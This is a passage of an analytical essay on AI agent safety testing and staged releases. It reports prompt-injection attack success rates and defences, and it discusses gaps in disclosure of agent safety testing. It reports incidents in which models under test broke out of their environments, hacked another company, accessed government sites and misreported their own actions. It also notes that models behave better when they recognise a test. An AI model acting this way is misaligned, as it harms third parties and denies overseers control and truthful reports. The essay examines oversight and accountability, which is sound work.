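With the best safeguards of November 2025, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 1.4% of the time in the first test and 16.7% in the second, about 12 times as often. Anthropic had also changed some test settings, but the main difference was that the new attacks were stronger. Someone who read only the 2025 result would have thought the product much safer than it was. Anthropic warned at the time that even a 1% rate was a "meaningful risk", and it deserves credit for later publishing the higher figure.

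In the newest results, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or two other recent models with the full safeguards, and 0.3% succeeded against a fourth, Fable 5, all in cases that Anthropic considered minor. Because of these results, Anthropic stopped requiring users to approve every action. A second program, a classifier, now compares each planned action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match, though users can go back to approving actions themselves. This may well be safer than relying on a person who is tired from reading many requests. But Anthropic trains its models on attacks that have worked before, so they will do better in tests with similar attacks than against a new kind.

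OpenAI's December 2025 update is also relevant to the early-release view. The company had trained a model to invent attacks on its own browser agent, and this automated attacker found some that human testers had missed and outsiders had not reported. OpenAI then gave all Atlas users a version with better defenses, about two months after launch. It did not need users to fall victim to these attacks to learn of them. It might have found them before October if the automated attacker was good enough by then, but OpenAI has not said whether it was. It also gave no success rates, so readers cannot tell how much the update helped.

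According to The Decoder, Perplexity reported that nearly 10% of attacks got past BrowseSafe, its system for detecting prompt injection. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's, because an attack that the detector misses may still fail if the agent ignores it.

Most developers of agents publish no safety test results. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and business tools. They collected public information and asked the developers to check and complete it. For 25 of the 30 agents, they found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about testing by outsiders. Of the 13 agents that could do the most without supervision, only four had published safety tests of the agent itself. The index measures disclosure, so some of these companies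 may have tested carefully and kept the results private, but customers could not have told them apart from companies that had not tested.

### When testing itself causes the harm

A review before launch assumes that a product is harmless until it reaches users. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally acted outside their test environment and breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Launch approval could not have prevented this, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that was mainly responsible.

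Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says that two employees had emailed senior executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. The reporters saw the messages, which are better evidence than memories of a conversation, though a few emails may not represent everything the executives said or did.

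OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline in its account. It says it ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to learn what the models could do. It was already monitoring many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI admits that some staff saw warning signs in late May and that the incident "should never have occurred". *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) adds that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that the test did not need to stop.

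The two employees had complained about a lack of monitoring during tests, and OpenAI later named the same gap as one cause of the incident. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved the monitoring already knowing what had happened. Even so, evidence that acting on a warning would have prevented harm is rarely this good.

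The evidence that competition was to blame is weaker. Releasing models "on time" could mean keeping up with a rival or keeping to a plan. The deadline also applied to models meant for release, so it may explain why executives refused to slow the testing programme, but not why OpenAI was testing this research model.

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) put more weight on management's role. They object to calling the agents "rogue" because the word draws attention away from the people who designed the tests and decided how to run them. They warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour may build the company's defence for it. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries and could obtain the rest of the emails.

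Anthropic and Meta reported similar trouble in the following weeks, both saying that their models had broken into real systems during tests before release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during security tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. Before a test of agents this capable begins, somebody has to review what the model could reach, who is watching and who can stop it.

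OpenAI has since adopted rules of this kind. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests models that have access to tools and are above a certain level of capability. For the most severe alarms, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default in June, when the staff on duty needed a reason to stop the test.

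### Pauses and staged releases in 2026

Companies may take more care with a model that can break into computer systems than with a chatbot that gives teenagers bad advice. Several of OpenAI's decisions in 2026 support this. After the July incident, it paused some of its training and delayed Astra, its next major model. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. Later that month, it paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

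OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that tests found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and fail to report accurately what it had done. Beaumont calls the decision a delay and IANS calls it a cancellation, but either way OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of a test result. Snap, by contrast, gave My AI to everyone five weeks after a newspaper published the chatbot's advice to supposed teenagers.

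However, most of this caution came after a public failure. According to the emails, before July OpenAI's executives knew of a concern about the same kind of severe risk and chose speed. Outsiders also pressed for some of the restraint. *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati) reports that the US government asked for the staged release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns. OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A company under investigation has more reason than usual to appear careful, though the decision may still have been sincere.

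Waiting may also have hurt OpenAI less than it would have hurt Google or Snap in 2023, since OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to offer customers. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, summarising an Axios report based on more than 20 interviews, says that OpenAI and Anthropic both continued to develop stronger models while restricting access to some of them. Researchers and executives at the two companies disagreed about how fast to go. The same report says that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave better than they would in real use, which is a problem for any review.

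The division between severe risk and everyday harm is also less clear for agents than for chatbots. The faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra could help to cause another break-in, but they could also lead an assistant to pay the wrong plumber and tell its user that nothing had gone wrong. A company that fixes them for security reasons therefore protects ordinary users too. It would still have to check separately for harms that an agent can cause while following instructions, such as buying diet pills for a 13-year-old who asks for them.

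Barez welcomed OpenAI's decision but said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Baronchelli compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, though he added that OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without the test results, outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI had held GPT-6 Astra to the same standard a few weeks earlier.
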